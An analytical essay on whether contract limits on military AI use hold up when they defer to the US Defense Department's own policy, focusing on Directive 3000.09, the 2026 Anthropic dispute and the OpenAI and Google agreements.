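# How durable are military AI safeguards that rest on the customer's own policy?

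## The customer, its directive and the 2026 contracts

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, and the contracts can limit how they use it. Some contracts prohibit a use directly. Others refer to customer policy, meaning rules that the buyer issues on its own authority, such as a defence ministry's policy on autonomous weapons. The buyer can change these rules without the consent of the supplier or the legislature.

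The main case is the US Department of Defense (the Department), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. In 2026 it pressed AI companies to let it use their systems for anything the law allows. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused, and the Department began removing Claude from its systems. OpenAI, Google and others reached agreements. OpenAI's agreement cites Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The protection this citation offers depends first on what sort of rule a directive is.

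### Who can change which rule

Seven kinds of rule can limit what the US military does with AI. In rough order of legal rank they are:

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it; courts can also change how they read the text | Years, often decades |
| Treaty | The parties together; the Senate must consent to new US commitments, but presidents have in practice withdrawn alone | Years to negotiate; often months to leave, after notice |
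| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months to years; for defence, usually in the annual authorisation act |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, normally after public comment | Months to years, with shortcuts |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | A day |
| Departmental directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Usually a long internal process, but no outside body has to agree |
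| Contract | The government and the supplier, by agreement | As fast as the two can agree |

A rule's legal rank is not a reliable guide to how quickly it can be changed. Treaties and statutes share a rank in US courts, which generally apply the later of the two when they conflict. Congress can therefore override a treaty at home as quickly as it can pass a bill, though the country still owes the other parties what it promised them. An agency normally has to publish a draft regulation and take comments, but agencies have ways to avoid the wait. By 1 October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, had issued its AI contract policy as a "deviation" from the acquisition regulation, so officials could use it immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

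A statute is the lowest level of rule that normally can't be changed without the agreement of someone outside the executive branch. Even then, officials may be able to act under powers they already hold. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a new command of that type needs authority from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials in charge wrote that if legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The parallel is loose, because creating a headquarters is different from loosening a limit on weapons, but it gives an idea of how much a secretary can attempt without a new law.

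Directive 3000.09 is internal policy rather than statute, and updating such documents typically takes a lengthy policy process, according to Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*). But the executive chooses how long that process takes, and a president can shorten it. One official, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current published text in January 2023, when she was Deputy Secretary. A 2023 statute requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The statute does not let the committees veto a change.

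Contracts come last because they cannot override any of the law above them and bind only the parties that sign. But the Department needs the supplier's consent to amend a contract, whereas it can amend its own directive alone. A limit that a supplier has written into a contract in plain words may therefore be harder for the Department to remove than a limit in its own policy, at least while the contract runs.

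### What the 2023 directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous system designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

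People outside the Department more often describe autonomy by a human's place in a "loop". The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human "in the loop", operator-supervised ones to a human "on the loop", and the remaining autonomous weapons to a human "out of the loop". The match is adequate, but the loop terms obscure two features of the definitions.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the Department's definition does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, arguably met the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The classification can also depend on how a military chooses to use the weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril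 that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, but the same drone would be classified differently under a procedure without that step.

The definition of a "specific target group" also matters, because a weapon that picks its own targets within such a group still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels, and it rules out a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

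The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This is the directive's best-known phrase, but the text never defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The research service interprets "human judgment" as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, so a weapon that then finds and attacks its targets alone can satisfy the requirement.

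The rules on testing are more concrete. The military must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended; if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Changes to the system after initial operational testing require further tests to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. This standard is also somewhat flexible, since the glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

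Certain autonomous weapons need senior review as well as ordinary testing. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment reviewing it in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

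Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets (equipment, not people), and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. An autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets fits none of these exceptions, so the senior officials must review it unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

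The directive bans no weapon, so the officials who review a proposed weapon may approve it. The Congressional Research Service says that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon has one by definition, but nothing obliges the Department to keep its weapons semi-autonomous. Just Security interprets the text to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it knows of no report to the contrary. Even if that is right, it describes only the approvals granted so far and does not limit future ones.

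The directive's scope leaves another gap, which may be the larger one for contracts with makers of language models. The directive covers weapon systems but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. A model that sifts intelligence and proposes targets to an officer is probably not a weapon system under the directive, even though its output may lead to a strike. Rosen points out that such uses, which fall short of lethal autonomy, are already well under way in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. It is unclear whether the directive's requirements for senior review and testing apply to them.

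### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and according to Rosen the administration accepted the company's usage restrictions at the time. The Department of War changed its terms on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed its AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Department must use models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services.

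In a shorter, less noticed order in the same memorandum, Hegseth told the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. He was thus reopening the Department's own rules while loosening the suppliers' restrictions.

"Any lawful use" lets the government use the system for any purpose the law permits, whether or not the supplier approves. "All lawful purposes" and "any lawful government purpose" are variants. The standard excludes, for example, attacks that violate the law of war and searches that violate the constitution. But it changes when the law changes, and it allows uses the law does not address. A departmental directive is not law in the sense that a statute is, so on the usual reading a use that merely departs from Directive 3000.09 would still be lawful. The government's own lawyers decide in the first instance what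 the law permits.

Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The law leaves both uses at least partly open. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, at massive scale, and he argued that the law had not caught up with this capability. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but held that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

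The Department objected on practical grounds. In mid-February a senior official told Axios that there was considerable grey area about what the two exceptions covered, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block an application (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The worry about vagueness has some merit, because the Department's own definitions do not clearly separate autonomous systems from others either, as the example of the scattered tanks shows. Amodei replied that, to the company's knowledge, the exceptions had not so far held up the military's use of its models.

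The Department gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won't give US military unconditional AI use* (2026). Amodei said it threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency-powers law, to force the safeguards out. He publicly refused on the 26th. According to his later statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), on the 27th President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, and news broke of a deal between the Department and OpenAI. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. It relied on a procurement statute that, according to Rosen, the government had previously applied to vendors with links to adversaries, such as China's Huawei. Anthropic sued, and by late September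 one federal court had ruled against the government while another had upheld a parallel designation, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February and added language on domestic surveillance on 2 March. The red lines it listed included both of Anthropic's, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general standard. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the contract as one of several layers of protection. The others include cloud-only deployment and a safety stack (the model training, filters and monitoring that a supplier runs around its system) that stays under OpenAI's control.

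On 1 May the Department announced agreements covering its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use". Google's terms reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose" (Reuters, carried by Hiru News as *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*). A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were still settling details of their contracts. Little is known about what limits the agreements contain. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

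OpenAI's published clause therefore gives the best available view of how such a limit works. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No statute or treaty now in force imposes a general requirement of that kind on the United States, so the limit depends largely on Department policy, which was soon under revision. On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Department to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). OpenAI had foreseen that policy might change and maintained that its contract holds the Department to the policies in force at the time of signing. Whether the contract's wording achieves that is open to doubt, and the other companies have not published theirs.

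## What it means for a contract to defer to the customer's policy

The limit OpenAI published applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Department itself may have written that rule. A deferring clause is a contract term whose content depends on the customer's policy. How much it protects the supplier depends on the drafting, above all on whether it follows the policy as it changes or holds the customer to an earlier version.

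### Four ways to write a limit

A *floating reference* points to a policy as it stands when the customer uses the system, so a later change to the policy changes the contract too. AI companies write floating references in their own favour. In its terms for customers on Google's Vertex platform, Anthropic (2024) made its acceptable use policy part of the contract and added that the policy "may be updated by Anthropic". Those terms put the risk of a change on the customer, whereas a military contract that defers to the Department's policy puts it on the supplier.

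A *dated reference* points to the version of a policy in force on a stated date. For example, Anthropic's terms for government buyers attach certain service terms to each order as they are "in effect as of the Order start date". The contract must also make the dated text binding. US procurement contracts often do this for standard clauses by listing each one with its date and stating that it has the same force as if it were written out in full.

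The parties can also copy the policy's words into the contract. This avoids any argument about which version applies or whether the contract adopts the policy, but the copied words may lose the definitions and procedures that surrounded them.

A *free-standing prohibition* is contract language that itself forbids a use, regardless of the customer's policy. The two exceptions that Anthropic demanded in February 2026 were meant to work this way.

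An invented example shows how much the four forms can differ. Suppose a defence ministry's policy requires a human operator to approve each attack by an armed drone. (Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule.) On 1 March the ministry signs a contract for an AI model that can control the drones. On 1 October it issues a new directive that drops the requirement, and the next day a commander wants to let the model choose and attack targets without human approval.

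If the contract contains a floating reference, the commander can go ahead. The ministry has broken no promise and did not need to ask the supplier. Unless the contract requires notice or the ministry publishes the new directive, the supplier may not know that the limit is gone.

A binding reference to the policy of 1 March would still prohibit the commander's attack, even though the ministry's current rules allow it. But the reference also preserves the old policy's exceptions. If that policy let a senior official waive approval in an emergency, the official can presumably still do so. The ministry's staff must also keep following a superseded policy for one supplier's product, and a ministry with eight suppliers might have to follow several. This is a fair practical argument for floating references, which give operators one set of rules and also incorporate any later tightening.

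Copied text would also stop the commander, and the ministry could not argue that the contract had never adopted the rule. But the ministry might still dispute what the rule means. If the contract copies the requirement that an operator "approve each attack" but leaves out the policy's definition of approval, the ministry could claim that an officer who signs off a list of targets in the morning has approved every attack made that afternoon.

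A contract that itself prohibited attacks without an operator's approval would block the commander even if the ministry had never had a policy on the subject. The ministry could still ask the supplier for an amendment or switch to a competitor's model. It could also dispute the wording, and any vague term would weaken the prohibition.

### OpenAI's clause, sentence by sentence

The first of the three sentences in OpenAI's published paragraph on weapons lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", as long as the use fits the applicable law, the Department's operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an analysis for the AI company Answer.AI, found that these qualifiers add little, since the mention of applicable law repeats the word "lawful" and operational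 requirements are whatever the Department's operations require. They thought the reference to protocols was the vaguest part, because no established protocols exist for this technology and the military could probably set its own.

The next sentence bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities". The sentence gives no date for any of these authorities, so on its face it is a floating reference.

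This prohibition may have covered little even when OpenAI signed. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. It is debatable whether this amounts to requiring "human control". If it does not, and no other rule requires it, the contract prohibits almost nothing here. Holding the Department to the 2023 text would then not help OpenAI.

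Only the last sentence, which concerns testing, names Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023). Under that sentence, the use of AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Department deploys it, to show that the system works as intended in realistic conditions. The sentence does not mention senior review or human judgment.

The contract therefore prohibits less than the red line OpenAI announced beside it, which was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." That red line has no exception for cases that policy does not cover. It may still hold, because OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards, but the published contract wording does not establish it.

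### Does the date hold the Department to the 2023 policy?

In OpenAI's view, the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must stay aligned with those standards even if the government later changes them. On X, a user asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the Department took "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or the law at the time of use. Mulligan replied that OpenAI had intended it to mean the law at signing. A court might give that intention some weight if the Department shared it when it signed, but Mulligan's reply does not show that it did.

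Howard and Versweyveld think OpenAI is mistaken. They argue that the testing sentence "is simply a statement of fact" about what the directive requires. It contains no words that make the directive part of the contract, and in their view it creates no duty for either party. If the Department changes the directive, it also changes the lawful purposes for which it may use the system.

Howard and Versweyveld also argue from case law that "lawful" normally means lawful at the time the parties perform the contract. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free passes for life in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court refused to make the railway honour the old promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the contracts required savings institutions to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard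 and Versweyveld say the Court took this to include statutes passed later. Parties who want to fix the law at the date of signing can write a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements. The text OpenAI published does not contain a freezing clause.

These cases are persuasive about the phrases "lawful purposes" and "applicable law", but less useful against the testing sentence. In *Mottley*, a new statute prohibited what the railway had promised, whereas a looser directive on weapons would still allow the Department to carry out any tests it had promised OpenAI. A department can promise a supplier to be stricter than its own policy requires, though whether a court would enforce that promise is a separate question. The dispute over the testing sentence is therefore about whether the Department made such a promise.

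OpenAI has a better case on that point than its critics allow. "Must undergo" is worded as an obligation. US courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every term some effect, and the sentence would add nothing to the contract if it merely described a directive that already binds the Department. The date also supports OpenAI's reading, because a reference to whatever directive is current wouldn't need one. But the sentence opens with "Per DoD Directive 3000.09", which attributes the duty to the directive, and lawyers often give a document's date just to identify it.

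Other commentators are divided on the testing sentence but agree that it offers little protection. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, could see a case that the sentence fixes the directive's current wording, but considered the directive "little practical barrier" anyway. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, concluded that if the law changed, the dated reference would at best contradict the general permission for all lawful purposes. It did not treat the later sentences as automatically overriding that permission. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed OpenAI employee Leo Gao's description of everything after "all lawful use" as mostly "window dressing".

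The date does not strengthen the bar on directing autonomous weapons, and if anything it weakens OpenAI's interpretation of that bar. The drafters dated their reference to the directive but left "Department policy" undated in the sentence before. A court could reasonably infer that they meant "Department policy" to include later changes. In the drone example, OpenAI's wording would probably let the commander proceed once the ministry had tested the system.

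An unpublished part of the contract could change this conclusion. Howard and Versweyveld accept that OpenAI might have held back a freezing clause, but they would be surprised, because the company presumably published the language that best supported its case. The unseen part is substantial. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment of 27 February, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, in which the government blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight".

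### The surveillance terms and the March amendment

OpenAI's original terms on surveillance also defer to outside rules. They require the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the presidential order that governs US intelligence work) and "applicable DoD directives". They prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The president can replace the executive order and the Department can rewrite its directives, though the Department cannot amend the Constitution.

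OpenAI's own employees criticised the terms, and some customers cancelled their accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first announcement had been rushed, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. The language added on 2 March bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

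The amendment is closer to a free-standing prohibition. Carson, whose comments thezvi reproduces, thought that if the Department applied it in good faith, it would go beyond existing law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data on Americans with little restriction. He then imagined how an "evil" general counsel would get round it. This lawyer would argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the amendment cites, defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight would be neither.

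The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of those users were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. A prohibition can therefore depend on the customer's definitions without mentioning the customer's policy, if it uses the government's legal terms.

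It is unclear whether the parties have changed these terms since March. As of July 2026, OpenAI's announcement had no later update. That month Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms under the 1 May announcement were the same as those of 28 February, and whether he planned to modify Directive 3000.09. By September, The Intercept had obtained only one contract for OpenAI's classified work, and it predates both the amendment and the May announcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that the signed agreement still reflected all three of the company's red lines. The underlying deal dates from summer 2025 and was to last two years, so unless the parties extend it, they will have to settle terms again around mid-2027.

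### What the other companies accepted or refused

The public knows much less about the other suppliers' terms. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the prototype contracts of July 2025 and later amendments, but by September the government had not released Google's or xAI's terms for classified networks.

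Even a released document may not be the final contract. One version of OpenAI's agreement called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Department said no active contract with the company contained it.

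Anthropic's earlier limits came from its own usage policy rather than the Department's, with an addendum that relaxed some civilian restrictions for government users. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites a company declaration that this policy would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from March 2025, when the Department began using the government version of Claude. Thezvi reports that the contract itself contained both prohibitions, though he had not seen its text and relied partly on private sources. The court found that the Department had apparently not objected to the usage policy before the dispute.

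The Department wanted to replace these limits with softer ones. Thezvi quotes a clause that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Department had sought. In it, the Department affirmed that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers regarded the last phrase as a loophole. If the Department decided that an override was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might exploit it, the clause would no longer require one. Directive 3000.09 leaves the same discretion by calling for "appropriate" levels of human judgment.

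Anthropic said publicly that the new language "made virtually no progress" on its two exceptions (Associated Press, carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says AI Company 'Cannot In Good Conscience Accede' To Pentagon*). But Thezvi reports that in the last days the Department became willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate", that the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons, and that the talks failed over the analysis of bulk data on Americans. If he is right, the Department could accept firmer language on autonomous weapons than OpenAI's published clause contains.

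Google's agreement for classified work, reached in late April, is known mainly from reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a clause in which the parties agree that, "without appropriate human oversight and control", the system is not meant for and "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The clause does not defer to any policy. It expressly covers target selection, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover when the AI only advises an officer. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the quoted text doesn't specify who decides which oversight is appropriate.

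Other reported terms suggest that the government decides. Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That may be slightly too harsh, since a court could treat an agreed statement about improper uses as part of the bargain. But the government would then reply that its oversight had been appropriate, and Google could point to little in the reported text to contradict it.

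| Agreement | Limit on autonomous weapons | What the limit depends on | Is the wording public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic's usage policy and, reportedly, the contract itself | No; known from testimony and commentary |
| Department's proposal to Anthropic, early 2026 | Requires "appropriate" oversight and an override "as appropriate" | The Department's judgement | One clause, as an official described it |
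| OpenAI, February 2026 | Bars independent direction of such weapons where a rule requires human control | Law, regulation and Department policy | Excerpts, published by OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026 | System "should not be used" for them without "appropriate" oversight | The meaning of "appropriate" | No; excerpts reported in the press |
| Other companies in the 1 May announcement | Unknown | Unknown | No |

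*Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports that one of the May suppliers said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. That could describe either a free-standing prohibition or a clause that defers to the customer's policy, like OpenAI's.

A limit that doesn't depend on the customer's policy can still be narrow. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, call Anthropic's two exceptions "quite minimal". The surveillance exception protects Americans and presumably nobody else. The weapons exception might not cover systems that recommend targets to a human, although these can also weaken human judgment over the use of force. Anthropic's exceptions were harder for the Department to change than OpenAI's clause, but they did not apply to many military uses of Claude.

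### The argument against deferring clauses

The case against relying on such clauses has three premises:

1. A deferring clause requires only what the customer's policy requires.
2. The customer alone can change that policy.
3. The customer will want to change it when the limit gets in its way.

If all three hold, the clause will fail when the supplier most needs it. Each of them is open to challenge.

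The premise that the clause requires only what the policy requires is true of floating references but not of well-drafted dated ones, which require what the policy required on the chosen date, even if the customer later revises it. OpenAI believes that it has such a contract, but the wording it has published supports that belief for testing at most. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about what a supplier could write than about what OpenAI wrote.

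Even a floating reference gives the supplier some protection, because it turns the customer's internal rule into a contractual promise. If a unit ignores a policy that is still in force, the Department breaches the contract as well as its own rules, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. The reference does not protect the supplier if people with the authority to change the policy do so.

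Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, stated the second premise in a comment that Howard and Versweyveld quote: the Department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants." The best reply is that the Department must explain any change to Directive 3000.09 to the defence committees, and Congress can respond with a statute. A published change also warns suppliers, who can object or try to renegotiate. This makes revisions politically harder, perhaps much harder for a conspicuous change such as dropping all testing of autonomous weapons. But the Department does not need the consent of the committees or the suppliers, so the premise still holds in the sense that matters to a supplier. The president's order in June to rewrite the directive, for example, did not need OpenAI's agreement.

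The prediction that the customer will want to change the policy is the most open to dispute of the three. In February the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Department still refused to put that in Anthropic's contract, explaining in a statement quoted by the court that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". The refusal doesn't show that the Department wants to develop such weapons, because a government can object to a supplier having a veto over something it has no wish to do.

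Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep restrictive rules. An untested weapon may attack friendly troops or fail in its mission, and senior officers may want a rule because it stops subordinates from taking risks. The people with authority to change a rule may therefore want to keep it even when it gets in the way of a particular operation.

Still, Parnell's statement described the Department's interests in one month of 2026, and a supplier needs protection in case the Department later changes its mind. Hegseth had already written in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. An official who believes that could easily come to see a testing requirement as a delay. The premise also holds if the Department's leaders even once value a forbidden use more than the rule against it. The best guide to how often that happens is what the Department has done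 with its own rules in the past.

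## Revision of the directive on autonomous weapons

The Department has revised Directive 3000.09 twice since 2012, lightly in 2017 and thoroughly in 2023, and in June 2026 the president ordered another revision. A contract that referred to whatever version of the directive was in force would have changed whenever the text did.

### The 2012 original and the change of 2017

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. It was the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Department of Defense said the directive was meant to assign responsibility for such weapons and to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

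Under the 2012 text, the Department had to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. This clause followed a general instruction on how the Department manages its directives.

An amended version appeared on 8 May 2017, early in Donald Trump's first term. In its summary, the Department of Defense called the changes "administrative" and said they updated titles and references. Nearly all of them did, but the department also removed the expiry clause without mentioning it in the summary. It probably did so because the general rules for directives had changed, rather than because of a decision about weapons. The amended text carries only Carter's name, although he had left office that January, so it does not show who approved the change.

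Deleting the expiry clause happened to make the directive more durable, because the Department did not replace the text until 25 January 2023, nine weeks after the original expiry date. But a supplier who relied on the directive would have had to compare the two versions to discover that the clause was gone.

### The 2023 reissue

Kathleen Hicks approved the new version as Deputy Secretary under President Biden. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Department's own account, attributes the revision to advances in technology and changes in the Department's structure and the security environment (Garamone, 2023). Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible, told reporters that the update was meant to clarify the language and was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

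The revised directive still requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The only change to its definition of an autonomous weapon system was to replace "human operator" with "operator", which the directive defines as a person. The requirements around this core changed substantially, some becoming stricter and others looser.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
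|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | The same | None |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints | Tighter |
| Changes to an approved autonomous weapon | No express rule on a new senior review | New review if the changes are substantial | Tighter |
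| Risks to people and objects that are not targets | No separate check | Reviewers must check them before development | Tighter |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases, or on board the crewed platforms they defend | Also networked defences located elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
| Uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications | Must not select new targets by themselves | No specific rule | Looser |
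| Military member of the review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman | Less senior |

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), his annotated copy of the new directive, he wrote that the added limit on area means the Department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also thought the procedural additions mattered. Under the old text, no step in the acquisition process made officials ask whether a weapon needed senior review, and it was unclear where to send a request. The 2023 text created a working group to advise officials, named an office to receive requests, and required officials to document any decision that a weapon was exempt.

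The revision also loosened some provisions. Scharre called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", though the new wording may only be more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat. The wider exemption for defensive weapons has a clearer effect. The Department no longer needs senior approval, as it did under the 2012 text, to put a supervised autonomous defence such as the Navy's Aegis system on an uncrewed ship. Scharre explained that the old limit on the exemption kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

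The deleted rule on lost communications is less straightforward, because the 2023 text partly replaces it. The 2012 text required uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons to be designed not to pick new targets if they lost contact with their operators, as often happens under jamming. A weapon that didn't meet this requirement wasn't banned, but it needed senior review. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one, so a drone built to choose its own targets when jammed still needs approval. But a drone that might do so because of poor design is now covered only by the general duty to minimise failures.

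The 2023 text also added a statement, relevant to the 2026 contracts, that the directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." This may only have clarified the scope, since the 2012 version also dealt with weapon systems, but it made it harder to argue that the directive covers a language model that recommends targets.

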